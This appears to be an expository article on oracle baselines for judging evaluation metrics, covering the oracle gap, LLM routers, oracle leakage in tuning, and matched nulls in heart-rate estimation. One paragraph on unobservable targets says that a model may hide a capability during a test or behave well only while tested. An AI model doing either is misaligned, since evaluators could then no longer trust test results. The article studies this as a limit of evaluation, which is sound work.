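# Judging evaluation metrics when the true target cannot be observed: oracle baselines and their limits

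## What an oracle baseline is and why the target may be out of sight

An oracle baseline is a reference result that an evaluator computes using the truth, which the methods under evaluation don't have. It shows how well those methods could have done with the same materials if they had known the truth. Statisticians have compared estimators with oracles since the 1990s. Computer scientists use oracle baselines to judge programs that pick a solver for each problem and, more recently, routers, which decide which of several language models should answer a question.

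An oracle baseline is useful because evaluation often relies on substitutes for the true target. For example, someone who wants to know whether an answer is correct may have only a confidence score. The baseline measures how much is lost by using the substitute.

### Terms

The *target* is the true quantity of interest, whether or not anyone can observe it. A *metric* is a computable score that stands in for the target. The *candidate pool* is the fixed set of answers, models or estimators to choose from. A *selector* is any rule for choosing from the pool, usually the rule that picks the candidate with the best metric score. An *oracle selector* has access to the target and always picks the best candidate in the pool. The *best fixed candidate* is the single candidate with the best average result when used for every case.

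Selectors link a metric to the target. A model's stated confidence and a grade from a second model have no common scale, but an evaluator can compare them by using each to choose answers and counting how many of the chosen answers are right.

Candidates can be settings as well as models. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studies majority voting over repeated answers from one model, and its candidates are the numbers of answers to sample, from 1 to 64. A case can also be a whole benchmark rather than a single question. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the oracle chooses one configuration for each benchmark, which gives 0.796, compared with 0.776 for the best fixed configuration.

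That difference is the *oracle gap*: the oracle selector's result minus the result of a stated comparator, normally the best fixed candidate. Write $O$ for the oracle's result, $C$ for the comparator's and $S$ for the result of the selector under test. The *fraction of the gap recovered* is

$$F = \frac{S - C}{O - C}.$$

A selector that matches the oracle has $F = 1$. One that gains nothing over the comparator has $F = 0$, and one that does worse has a negative $F$.

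Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Algorithm Selection*, trace the algorithm selection problem to a 1976 paper by John Rice. They call the oracle selector the "virtual best solver" and the best fixed candidate the "single best solver". The direction of the scale varies in this field, so readers should check it before interpreting figures. Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, report the gap that remains, $1 - F$, so 0 is perfect and anything above 1 is worse than always running the single best solver. They converted the results of the 2017 competition, which had used the opposite convention.

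### Ten questions and three models

Suppose three models answer ten questions, and the evaluator has the answer key.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Model B | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Model C | | | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | |

Model A is the best fixed candidate, with a score of 0.6. The oracle selector picks a right answer whenever at least one model gives one, which happens on every question except 10, so it scores 0.9. The oracle gap of 0.3 comes from questions 7, 8 and 9, where A is wrong and some other model is right. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, prove that under right-or-wrong scoring, the gap over the best fixed model always equals the probability that this model fails while at least one other succeeds. A weak model can therefore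 raise the oracle score. C is right only twice, but without it the oracle score drops to 0.8.

A selector that scores 0.7 recovers $(0.7 - 0.6)/(0.9 - 0.6)$, or one third of the gap, when measured against the best fixed candidate. It recovers $(0.7 - 0.433)/(0.9 - 0.433)$, or 57%, when measured against a random choice of model, which scores 0.433 on average. The choice of comparator can even change the sign of the result. A selector that scores 0.5 is worse than always using A, so $F = -1/3$, but it recovers 14% of the gap when measured against random choice.

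So a fraction means very little without a named comparator. Chen (2026) goes further in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, arguing that a percentage of "the routing gap" is undefined until the comparison policy, its training data and its evaluation protocol are all named.

$F$ also depends on how the evaluator averages. Suppose the selector scoring 0.7 wins questions 7 and 8 but loses question 1, which A had right. Over all ten questions, it recovers a third of the gap. If the evaluator instead computes $F$ question by question, the formula divides by zero wherever A already matches the oracle. Those questions drop out, including the loss on question 1, and the average over the remaining three is two thirds. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) reports a similarly wide difference for one selector that picks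 solvers for the travelling salesman problem, with 48% in aggregate and 76% as the per-instance average over the small subset without ties. The aggregate is the safer figure to report because it includes the losses.

Published fractions vary widely. Kerschke and colleagues report that state-of-the-art selectors for combinatorial problems close between 25% and 96% of the gap. For language models, Shihab and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks and found gaps of 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points, of which the strongest router that chose from the prompt alone recovered between 7.5% and 14.4%. Kerschke and colleagues say that selection works well when the candidates have complementary strengths and easily computed features of the problem reveal which candidate will do well, which may help explain this range. The oracle gap measures only the complementary strengths.

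When the gap is small, a few correct answers can change $F$ substantially. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the best single model solves 96.13% of problems, and choosing the model with the highest estimated success on each problem raises that to 97.40%. The gap is 1.27 points, or about 13 problems in a thousand, so three more correct answers per thousand would raise $F$ by almost 0.25. Reports of $F$ should always include the gap.

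### Why nobody can see the target

The ten-question example came with an answer key, but real evaluations often have none. What an evaluator can do about that depends a good deal on why the key is missing.

The effect of a treatment on one patient can never be observed, however much time or money is spent. It is the difference between the patient's outcome with the treatment and the outcome without it, and Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023) point out in *Hyperparameter Tuning and Model Evaluation in Causal Effect Estimation* that one of the two is always missing.

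**The target may become known only after the decision.** A router that picks a model based on the prompt must choose before any model has answered. Similarly, a forecast of a patient's blood pressure, one of the applications in *Personalized Online Machine Learning* (Malenica, Phillips and colleagues, 2021), cannot be scored until the reading is taken. In these cases an evaluator can compute the oracle in full, but not in time for the selector to use it.

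**Labels take too many resources.** *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020) notes that measuring an algorithm's performance usually takes so many resources that trying every candidate on a problem is infeasible. Marking every answer is likewise infeasible when only a specialist can do it, but an evaluator with a limited budget can still label a sample.

**The target exceeds human judgement.** Suppose a model produces a long technical argument and no available reader can tell a sound version from a persuasive wrong one. A larger budget would buy more judgements, but they would still measure persuasiveness. The labels are then just another metric, and an oracle built from them would inherit their mistakes.

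An evaluator can have a complete record of a test and still not observe the target, which is what the model can do, or would do, outside the test. A model that scores low on a capability test may lack the capability, or it may have the capability and not have used it. Likewise, a model that behaves well during a safety test may behave badly elsewhere.

These conditions can overlap. The long-run harm from a medical decision may become visible only after years, and then only to an expensive expert.

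### Two things that people call an upper bound

An oracle selector bounds other selectors without exception, and the proof takes one line. Let $r_{ik}$ be the result of candidate $k$ on case $i$. A selector that picks candidate $s(i)$ gets $r_{i,s(i)}$, and

$$r_{i,s(i)} \le \max_k r_{ik}$$

on every case, hence also on average. Nothing in this depends on how clever the selector is or what information it uses. A selector can equal the oracle but never beat it.

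The proof requires the oracle and the selector to share the same cases, recorded results, measure and pool of candidates. An oracle that maximises accuracy doesn't limit how few resources a selector can use. It also doesn't bound a rule that *combines* candidates instead of choosing one. If two models estimate a quantity at 90 and 108 and the truth is 100, their average is 99, which is closer than either estimate. For pairs of language models, *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) derives an upper limit for any method that selects between the two answers, and shows that pooling the answers can exceed this limit only by correcting cases that both models get wrong on their own. This effect was negligible in the paper's experiments, but it can be large with numerical estimates.

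There may also be no real selector that can get near the bound. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* describes its oracle as "an upper bound, not a method", and that description applies to all oracle baselines.

Unlike an oracle selector, a *ceiling model* is a model trained on true labels and used as a reference for models trained without them. A model trained some other way may surpass its score, because the ceiling model was trained once, on a finite number of labels. The score is therefore not a true upper bound, though researchers sometimes call it one. A fraction above 1 is a possible finding when the upper reference point is a ceiling model. When the reference is an oracle selector, a fraction above 1 means that the evaluator has made an arithmetical error or has compared results from different pools, cases or measures.

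### Where the comparison comes from

The statistical version begins with a problem of noisy measurement. There are $n$ unknown numbers $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$, and a statistician observes each one with independent noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$. For each number the statistician may keep the observation, at an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, or replace it with zero, at a squared error of $\mu_i^2$. Keeping is better when $\mu_i^2 > \varepsilon^2$. Someone who knew the $\mu_i$ would always take the smaller error and end up with a total of

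$$R_{\text{oracle}} = \sum_i \min(\mu_i^2, \varepsilon^2).$$

Nobody can apply this rule from the data alone, because it uses the numbers the statistician wants to estimate. Johnstone (1998), in *Oracle Inequalities and Nonparametric Function Estimation*, calls the result the ideal risk and treats it as a benchmark for real estimators to approach.

An *oracle inequality* limits how far short a real estimator can fall. David Donoho and Iain Johnstone proved one in 1994 for soft thresholding, a rule that pulls every observation towards zero by $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\log n}$ and sets to zero those that are smaller than this. Its expected error is at most

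$$(2\log n + 1)\,(\varepsilon^2 + R_{\text{oracle}}),$$

whatever the $\mu_i$ happen to be. For $n = 1000$ the factor is about 15. That sounds loose, but suppose only five of the thousand numbers are large and the rest are zero. The ideal risk is then $5\varepsilon^2$ and the guarantee about $89\varepsilon^2$, while keeping every observation costs $1000\varepsilon^2$. And Johnstone shows that, without further knowledge of the $\mu_i$, no estimator can improve on the factor $2 \log n$ as $n$ grows.

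The same survey provides the material to construct a case where an estimator with no access to the truth beats this oracle. Let every $\mu_i$ equal $\varepsilon$. Keeping an observation and zeroing it now give the same expected error, so the oracle's total is $1000\varepsilon^2$. The James–Stein estimator, which shrinks all observations by one common factor computed from the data, has an expected error of at most about $502\varepsilon^2$. It can beat the oracle because the oracle can only keep or zero each observation, not partially shrink it.

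A second line of work concerns cross-validation, the practice of fitting candidate estimators on one part of the data and comparing them on the rest. The best choice depends on the unknown distribution that produced the data, and for that reason van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation*, call it an oracle. They prove that cross-validation comes close to it anyway. In the form given by van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, for bounded losses with suitably controlled variance,

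$$\text{excess error of the chosen estimator} \;\le\; (1 + 2\lambda)\,(\text{excess error of the oracle's choice}) + 2C(\lambda)\,\frac{1 + \log K}{np},$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates, $n$ the number of observations, $p$ the share held out, and $\lambda$ any positive number, with a constant $C(\lambda)$ that depends on it. Because $K$ enters through its logarithm, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the last term by only about 2.4. (This oracle picks one estimator for a whole data set. It is an oracle selector if each data set counts as a case; over the individual observations it behaves like a best fixed candidate.)

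Cross-validation gets close to the oracle here because the statistician can see the outcome of every held-out observation, even though the distribution is hidden. Its success doesn't prove that a good procedure can always get close to an oracle that nobody can compute. *Causal Q-Aggregation for CATE Model Selection* (2023), which deals with estimates of treatment effects, shows that when the loss itself has to be estimated, the guarantee picks up additional error terms. These terms vanish if the missing parts of the loss are known.

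### The reliance on transfer

Running an oracle selector requires a verdict on every candidate for every case, so eight models on 300 questions require 2,400 verdicts. With these, an evaluator can compute the oracle gap and exactly how much of it a metric recovers. Most people who want to rely on a metric don't have these verdicts, so they have no baseline.

Evaluators usually get around this by computing the baseline on a *test bed with known truth*, meaning data or models built so that the evaluator knows the target but the method under test does not. Machlanski and colleagues use benchmark data that include the outcomes under both treatments. They find that choosing estimators by existing metrics gives significantly worse results than choosing by the truth, which they note is not possible in practice. Applying such a finding to real patients requires *transfer*, the assumption that a metric's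 accuracy on the test bed holds where people will use it.

The selector's result on the ten questions may not transfer to new ones. Suppose it recovered a third of the gap by picking the answer from whichever model reports the highest confidence. On a new set of questions, model C might be confident and wrong most of the time, and the selector could score well below model A. Without an answer key, its output would look the same as before.

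How much an evaluator must rely on results transferring from the test bed to actual use depends on why the target cannot be observed. If the truth is merely late or expensive, the evaluator can wait, or pay for a few hundred labels from actual use, and compare them with the test bed. No such sample exists for the effect of a treatment on one patient, for answers beyond any available judge or for behaviour that a model may withhold. The evaluator then has to argue from cases where somebody knew the truth, which differ from the real cases in at least that respect.

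## Deciding what the oracle is allowed to know

An oracle selector chooses after seeing the outcomes. Someone building a router usually wants to know how well a rule could do with only the information available before the decision, and that score can be far from the oracle's.

Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of each other. Both fail on a quarter of the questions, so the oracle scores 75%. Any router that must choose a model in advance scores 50%. The 25-point gap is due entirely to luck, so no router can recover any of it. The next section shows how to measure such luck.

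Now suppose that half the questions are about history and half about chemistry, and that the two models do as follows:

| | Only A right | Only B right | Both right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 35% | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Chemistry | 15% | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| All questions | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The bottom row is the same as for the two unpredictable models, with each model right half the time and the oracle scoring 75%. But a rule that sends history questions to A and chemistry questions to B scores 60%. If some feature of the question identified exactly the cases where only B is right, a rule could use it to reach 75%. The oracle gap is computed from the bottom row alone, so an evaluator can't use it to tell which of these situations holds.

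### Four scores in order

Shihab and colleagues separate these cases by asking the evaluator to declare a *signal*, which is exactly the information a router has before it decides. It might be the prompt, a subject tag or the length of the question. Let $R_m$ be 1 if model $m$ is right and 0 otherwise, let $Z$ be the signal, and let $\Pi$ be the set of routers that somebody has tested, including the trivial ones that always use the same model. Then

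$$\underbrace{\max_m \mathbb{E}[R_m]}_{\text{best fixed model}} \le \underbrace{\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi(Z)}]}_{\text{best tested router}} \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_m \mathbb{E}[R_m \mid Z]\big]}_{\text{best possible router given } Z} \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_m R_m\big]}_{\text{outcome oracle}}.$$

The third score comes from a rule that picks, for each value of the signal, the model most likely to be right. This rule is still a kind of oracle, because nobody knows exactly how likely each model is to be right, but it doesn't use the outcomes. When the signal is the subject, the first, third and fourth scores in the example are 50%, 60% and 75%.

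The first two scores are equal when no tested router beats the best fixed model on average. The second and third are equal when some tested router picks a model with the highest chance of success at almost every value of the signal.

The best possible router does no better than the best fixed model when that model is the most likely to answer correctly, or tied for it, at every value of the signal. A signal can therefore predict difficulty well and still be useless for routing. For example, if long questions are hard for every model and the same model is best on both short and long ones, knowing a question's length doesn't improve routing.

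The third score equals the fourth if and only if each value of the signal identifies a model that is right whenever any model is. The signal does not have to indicate whether that model will be right.

A failed router gives a value for the second score but doesn't determine the third. The router may be unable to represent the best rule, or training may not have found it. The training labels may also be poor. When several models answer a question correctly and the evaluator marks only one as the right choice, the router has to learn an arbitrary label.

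Shihab and colleagues used deterministic decoding in their experiments, so a given model always produces the same answer to the same prompt. In principle, the prompt therefore determines which models will be right, and the best possible router given the whole prompt equals the outcome oracle. But that router would have to work out what each model will answer and whether the answer is correct, and anything able to do that could answer the question itself. When routers fail in such an experiment, they lack a practical way to extract the information, even though the prompt contains it.

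An evaluator can estimate the third score directly when the signal takes only a few values. For each subject and model, the evaluator computes the share of all questions that are in that subject and that the model answers correctly, then adds up the largest share from each subject. In the example, A's share is 30% for history and 20% for chemistry, B's is 20% for history and 30% for chemistry, and the total is 60%. Shihab and colleagues put a confidence interval around every share and combine the limits in the same way. If the upper limit for the total is barely above the best fixed model's score, no router that sees only the subject can help much.

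That verdict applies to the subject tag, not to the prompt the tag was derived from. Finer tags don't solve this, because once every question has its own tag, the sum counts a question as correct if any model got it right, just as the outcome oracle does.

### An audit of eight small models

Shihab and colleagues measured most of these quantities for eight open models from six families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and MMLU (57 academic subjects). The routers saw the prompt, and most of them estimated each model's chance of being right and picked the model with the highest chance. The researchers rotated the training data so that no router was scored on a question it had trained on.

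| Benchmark | Questions | Best fixed model | Outcome oracle | Gap, in points | 95% interval for the gap | Gain of best router, in points | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 300 | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 | 1.6 to 18.1 | 1.4 | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 300 | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 | 16.2 to 39.3 | 2.6 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 200 | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 | 4.1 to 35.6 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
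| MMLU | 300 | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 | 18.1 to 42.6 | 2.3 | 7.6% |

The gains are small in absolute terms too. They come to 4, 8, 3 and 7 questions.

The intervals are wide because they account for a problem that most reports of an oracle gap ignore. Evaluators normally pick the best fixed model using the same questions on which they compute the gap. Luck helps the winner, so its score is too high on average and the estimated gap is on average slightly too small. The selection therefore doesn't create a gap where none exists. But an ordinary interval is calculated as if the model had been chosen in advance, so it no longer has the stated chance of covering the true gap. On ARC-Challenge, the ordinary interval runs from 6.6 to 13.6 points, less than half the width of the valid one.

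For example, in a pilot run, four models answered 150 HellaSwag questions. They got 35, 44, 75 and 83 right, and at least one model was right on 122. The estimated gap between the best single model and the oracle is therefore 39 questions, or 26 percentage points.

1. Decide on a total error rate of 5%. Give half of it to the oracle's score and share the other half equally among the models, which makes 2.5% for the oracle and 0.625% for each of the four.
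2. Compute an exact binomial interval for the oracle's score at 97.5% confidence (the Clopper–Pearson interval, which standard statistical software provides). For 122 out of 150 it runs from 73% to 88%.
3. Do the same for each model at 99.375% confidence. For 83 out of 150 the interval runs from 44% to 66%, and both limits are higher than those of the other three models.
4. For the lower limit of the gap, subtract the highest upper limit of any model from the oracle's lower limit, which gives 73 − 66 = 7 points. For the upper limit, subtract the highest lower limit of any model from the oracle's upper limit, which gives 88 − 44 = 44 points. Replace a negative lower limit with zero.

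The chance that at least one of the five intervals misses its true value is at most 2.5% + 4 × 0.625% = 5%. When none misses, the accuracy of the truly best model, whichever model that is, lies between the two model limits used in step 4. This argument doesn't require the models to fail independently, and they usually don't.

A simpler method is to choose the comparator model on one half of the questions. On the other half, the evaluator counts how often that model fails while another succeeds, and computes a single binomial interval. For HellaSwag in the pilot, this interval runs from 17 to 38 points. On the pilot's other two benchmarks, the lower limits are also above zero, whereas the four-step interval starts at zero. The result measures the gap over one named model, which may not be the best in the pool, but anyone already using a model will probably care about that gap anyway.

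Shihab and colleagues also applied this method to a family of eleven rules, consisting of the eight fixed models and three trained routers. On all four benchmarks, the interval for the best rule's gain over the best fixed model starts at zero, and the upper limits run from 12 to 21 points. It is therefore unclear whether any of these routers helps. The results do show that no rule in the family closes the whole oracle gap, with at least 1.1 points remaining on ARC-Challenge and 17.5 on MMLU.

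### How far other routers get

A larger comparison makes it less likely that these three routers were a bad choice. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best configurations stayed 10.6 to 29.4 points below the outcome oracle, and the top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. The researchers then built a training set of about 300,000 questions, more than ten times the size of the original. Together with larger text encoders and fuller training, it raised the accuracy of eight routers by an average of 1.24 points.

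Their explanation is that routers learn which models are strong overall but little about which model suits which question. On one benchmark, at most three of the nine models could answer 14% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 65% of the gap. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers a different signal, such as the beginning of each model's answer. This would change both the second and third scores. A later section covers selectors that read answers.

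It also helps to compare a router with an oracle that knows less. Shihab and colleagues quote average scores from LLMRouterBench, a collection of 33 models and 21 data sets. The best single model scores 68.01 and the best of the routers they list scores 71.94. An oracle that picks one model per data set, using the test results, scores 73.10, while the outcome oracle scores 91.64. The router thus recovers 17% of the gap to the outcome oracle and 77% of the gap to the data-set oracle. Both figures are correct. The second suggests that the router has learned roughly what it could from knowing which data set a question came from. (The data-set oracle isn't a strict bound on this router, which sees individual questions and could in principle do better.)

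### Dropout prediction on edX

The comparator can also have forbidden information. In *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*, Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues (2026) studied five models that predict dropout from an introductory computing course on edX, an online learning platform. Each model uses 14 days of a student's activity to predict whether the student will be inactive for the next 14. For each student, a selector chooses which model's prediction to use.

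In the main experiment, with 800 students for training and 200 for testing, the best single model was right 76.2% of the time and the oracle 82.5%, a gap of 6.3 points. The learned selectors, which included a classifier trained to imitate the oracle's choices and several reinforcement-learning methods, scored between 74.3% and 75.3%. All of them did worse than the best single model, so the computed fraction of the gap recovered is negative for each.

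But Crosse and colleagues picked the "best single model" by its accuracy on the test students, and they say this is a hindsight reference, not a rule anyone could deploy. Hindsight gives an advantage when there are only 200 test students. When they repeated the experiment with 8,000 training students and 2,000 test students, the imitating classifier tied with the hindsight choice at 75.3%. A model chosen by its training accuracy, as a university could actually do, scored 74.4%, which was 0.9 points behind the selector. The selector also beat this comparator at all three smaller training sizes. Crosse and colleagues call the lead suggestive, which seems right for a difference of this size at one institution. So whether the selector looks slightly harmful or slightly useful depends largely on whether the comparator was chosen using the test results.

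The study also shows a problem with training a selector on an oracle's choices. In 78% of the training cases, at least two of the five models were right, so the oracle's label often recorded a preference between equally good options. The selectors matched the oracle's choice for between 36% and 52% of test students, yet their accuracy hardly differed.

The authors conclude that the students' recorded features don't identify the winning model well enough. Their evidence is that, on average, only 39% of the ten most similar training cases shared the same oracle choice, though they acknowledge that arbitrary labels would also lower that figure. Several different learners failed on the same features, which makes a fault in any one of them a less likely explanation, but doesn't show that no rule using those features would work.

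### When the oracle leaks into the method

When the oracle knows more than any selector could, people may expect too much of a selector. The opposite error is to let a method use the oracle's knowledge and report the result as the method's own.

This happens most easily while tuning *hyperparameters*, the settings that training doesn't learn, such as the learning rate. Developers try many settings and keep the one that does best on a validation set. In *partial-label learning*, each training example comes with several possible labels, and the algorithm isn't told which is true. Researchers study it because true labels are expensive. Yet *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers tune most of the field's algorithms on a validation set with true labels. When such labels are available, they may be more useful for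 training. In the paper's pilot experiment, many algorithms that need little tuning gained more from training on the labelled validation data than from being tuned on it.

The field of *domain generalisation* had faced the same problem earlier. It aims to build models that work on a kind of data they have never seen, for instance sketches after training on photographs and paintings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz pointed out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that many papers didn't say how they had chosen hyperparameters, so they could have used the test data. They argued that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers say how to tune it without that data.

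For algorithms that were still incomplete in this sense, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed tuning on the test domain if researchers labeled the results as oracle-selected and limited how often they queried that domain. Without a limit, a researcher could train on the test domain. Their own limit was 20 queries per algorithm, one for each setting tried. They also ruled out *early stopping*, in which the researcher checks the score throughout training and keeps the best-scoring version of the model, and used only the final state of each model. As an alternative, they mentioned adding random noise to each accuracy before the researcher sees it. Even with the limit, they didn't accept the procedure as a valid benchmark, because its results can be too optimistic, since it uses the test domain, or too pessimistic, since the limit reduces the number of settings considered.

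Wang and colleagues adopted the rule of one query per setting for partial labels. Three of them later published figures that show how much this rule limits access to the true labels, in the review *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026). On image data, they tried 20 settings per data split and recorded performance every 1,000 steps of a 60,000-step run. A researcher following the rule would consult the true labels 20 times per split, compared with 1,200 times if early stopping could use them at every recorded step. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama say this unrestricted version may be the most common criterion in partial-label papers.

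How much the extra access matters varies enormously between algorithms. The 2025 benchmark compares both versions with a label-free metric called the *covering rate*, the share of predictions that fall within an example's set of possible labels. These are test accuracies for three algorithms on one of its image data sets:

| Algorithm | Tuned by covering rate | True labels, one query per setting | True labels with early stopping |
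|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | 85.95% | 85.91% | 86.03% |
| MCL-GCE | 60.57% | 32.31% | 62.26% |
| DIRK | 85.90% | 85.74% | 85.60% |

Access to the true labels barely improved PRODEN's results. MCL-GCE did far worse with restricted access than with no access, probably because its accuracy collapses late in training. Selection by covering rate could use a model from earlier in training, while the restricted oracle had to use the last one. DIRK did slightly worse with unrestricted access than with the label-free metric, which can happen because the oracle saw the true labels of the validation examples, while the table reports accuracy on different examples. The last column is therefore not a strict upper bound, although the benchmark paper describes it as an upper bound.

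The leak can also hide a method's complete failure. In *positive-unlabelled learning* the algorithm gets some examples known to be positive and a mass of unlabelled ones, with no known negatives. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that many papers nonetheless tune on validation sets containing negatives. They compared this with a *proxy accuracy* that needs no negatives. Let $\pi$ be the share of positives in the population, $t$ the share of positives that the classifier gets right and $u$ the share of negatives it gets right. If the unlabelled examples are a random sample of the population, the proxy is

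$$2\pi t + \Pr(\text{classified negative}) = 2\pi t + \pi(1-t) + (1-\pi)u = \underbrace{\pi t + (1-\pi)u}_{\text{accuracy}} + \pi.$$

In expectation, the proxy equals the true accuracy plus a constant, so it ranks classifiers correctly. It requires a value for $\pi$ and enough validation data.

On one image task, an algorithm called Holistic-PU reached 81.8% when the researchers tuned it on true labels but only 50.2%, about what guessing would give, when they tuned it by the proxy. Another algorithm, PUe, reached 80.5% with true labels and 77.9% with the proxy. Holistic-PU would therefore rank above PUe in a paper that used true labels for tuning, and a reader who chose it for that reason but had no labeled negatives to tune on would end up with a useless classifier. The difference between the two scores for each algorithm is an oracle gap, which measures how much performance drops when tuning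 relies on the proxy. It is worth publishing as long as the oracle-tuned score appears in its own column. The researchers include oracle-tuned scores only for comparison and recommend label-free criteria for future work.

### What to declare

Readers can interpret an oracle baseline only if the report specifies what information each party had and when. A statement for the main edX experiment might read: "The oracle had the true outcome and all five predictions for each of the 200 test students. The evaluators chose the comparator using the same students' outcomes. The selectors used 28 measures of a student's activity, the type of course, and the five predicted probabilities and their average. They were trained on data from 800 other students."

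Shihab and colleagues want anyone who claims a gain from a router to report the pool of models and the extent of the hyperparameter search. If the search used true labels, the report should also say how many times anyone consulted them, whether early stopping was allowed, and whether a user of the method would have such labels.

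## Measuring how much of the oracle gap is chance

The 25-point oracle gap for the two unpredictable models was entirely due to chance, and chance adds more in a larger pool. With five models that each have an independent 50% chance of success, the oracle scores 97% because only one has to succeed. The oracle picks after seeing all the results, so it can use good luck anywhere in the pool and almost always avoid bad luck.

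Projects still base decisions on the raw gap. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) describes a pilot with 14 models whose team had decided to build a router if the oracle beat the best single model by at least 5 points. The oracle got 274 of 294 items right and the best model 245, a gap of 9.9 points. Fixing the threshold in advance was good practice, but nobody had worked out how large a gap chance alone would produce. If each of the other 13 models had an independent 3% chance of getting each of the 49 items the best model missed right, together they would get about 16 of them, enough to exceed the 5-point threshold.

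### The error of K blind guesses

The effect of luck is easiest to calculate for numerical estimates. Suppose someone makes $K$ independent guesses at a quantity, spread evenly over the range from $a$ to $b$, with no information about the true value $y$. A single guess misses by more than $t$ with probability $1 - 2t/(b-a)$, provided $y$ is at least $t$ away from both ends of the range. All $K$ guesses miss by more than $t$ with that probability raised to the power $K$. The expected error of the closest guess is the integral of this over $t$:

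$$\int_0^{(b-a)/2} \left(1 - \frac{2t}{b-a}\right)^K dt = \frac{b-a}{2(K+1)}.$$

This is approximate because $y$ may lie near one end, where there is less room for guesses on that side. With many guesses the correction is negligible, because the closest guess is almost always much closer to $y$ than the nearer end is.

For heart rates between 45 and 180 beats per minute and 168 guesses, the result is 135/338, or 0.40 beats per minute. An oracle could therefore select a nearly correct heart rate from guesses made without measuring a pulse.

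### A pulse from the wrong recording

The formula comes from *Oracle Headroom Without Signal* (Rahman, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which used it to examine heart-rate estimates from thermal video of faces. The researchers had 96 recordings of 24 people, and an ear sensor supplied the true rate. From each recording they took the average temperature of each of six regions of the face and the output of a trained neural network. They ran these seven signals through 24 combinations of processing settings, producing 168 candidate estimates for every 10-second window. Most of the settings pick the strongest frequency within a fixed band, so they return a plausible heart rate even when the signal contains no heartbeat.

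| Rule | Average error, beats per minute |
|---|---|
| Oracle selector, 168 candidates | 0.91 |
| Always answer 74.6, the average true rate | 8.61 |
| Best fixed candidate | 10.74 |
| Best of 12 signal-quality measures, used as a selector | 18.03 |

The oracle gap is 9.83 beats per minute. A constant answer that ignores the video is more accurate than the best fixed candidate and all the quality measures, and the oracle itself does worse than 168 blind guesses would. A developer who saw only the oracle and the signal-quality measure might wrongly conclude that a better measure could remove 95% of the error.

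The formula alone can't show how much of the gap is chance, because real candidates aren't independent or evenly spread. Candidates that share a signal or a filter tend to agree, so they count as fewer guesses than their number. The 168 candidates counted as 73 guesses. Candidates that cluster around common heart rates can count as more guesses than their number, and random subsets of ten counted as 13.5.

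Rahman and colleagues therefore also ran *matched nulls*, which repeat the oracle calculation after removing the information of interest. They processed four substitute signals with the same 24 settings on the same windows and compared the results with those for the real forehead signal.

| Signal | What it keeps of the real signal | Oracle error, 24 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Nothing | 11.34 |
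| Forehead readings in random order | The temperature values | 11.05 |
| Noise dominated by slow drift | The balance of slow and fast changes | 6.92 |
| Forehead from another recording | Everything except the link to this heartbeat | 4.62 |
| Forehead from the right recording | Everything | 4.61 |

Using the right recording instead of the wrong one improves the result by 0.01 beats per minute. Almost all the improvement over white noise comes from skin temperature drift, which is similar in every recording. A filter turns this slow drift into an oscillation near the bottom of its band, which can be mistaken for a slow pulse.

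The series also shows why the null has to match. The formula gives an error of 2.70 for 24 blind guesses, but white noise does far worse because 24 settings applied to one noise signal give similar answers. If the wrong recording had given an error of 11, the right one's 4.61 would have been good evidence of a pulse, even though it is worse than 2.70. Rahman and colleagues suggest the formula as a quick check, and say that an oracle error not clearly below the formula's value isn't evidence of information by itself. I agree, but such an error isn't evidence that information is absent either.

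The study's main weakness is that the "other recording" usually came from the same person in a different condition, such as resting instead of doing arithmetic. If the signal carried a person's typical heart rate, the other recording would carry it too, and the comparison would miss it. Two other results make this less worrying. Across all recordings, the correlations between the regional estimates and the true rate ran from −0.20 to 0.02. The same processing did detect breathing, with a lower error for the right recording than for other people's in 15 of 20 cases.

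The null covers only 24 of the 168 candidates and uses one substitute per recording, too few to show how much the result varies by chance. There are no confidence intervals across participants. Excluding invalid estimates also meant that the rules weren't all scored on the same windows. The conclusion applies to averages over fixed rectangles of skin and to one neural network, and a method that tracked individual blood vessels might still find a pulse.

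Several of the same researchers had earlier reported that an oracle reduced the error in breathing rates estimated from ordinary video, from 3.03 to 0.44 breaths per minute. They attributed the gap to poor prediction of signal quality. They now say that such figures cannot be taken as attainable accuracy without a matched null.

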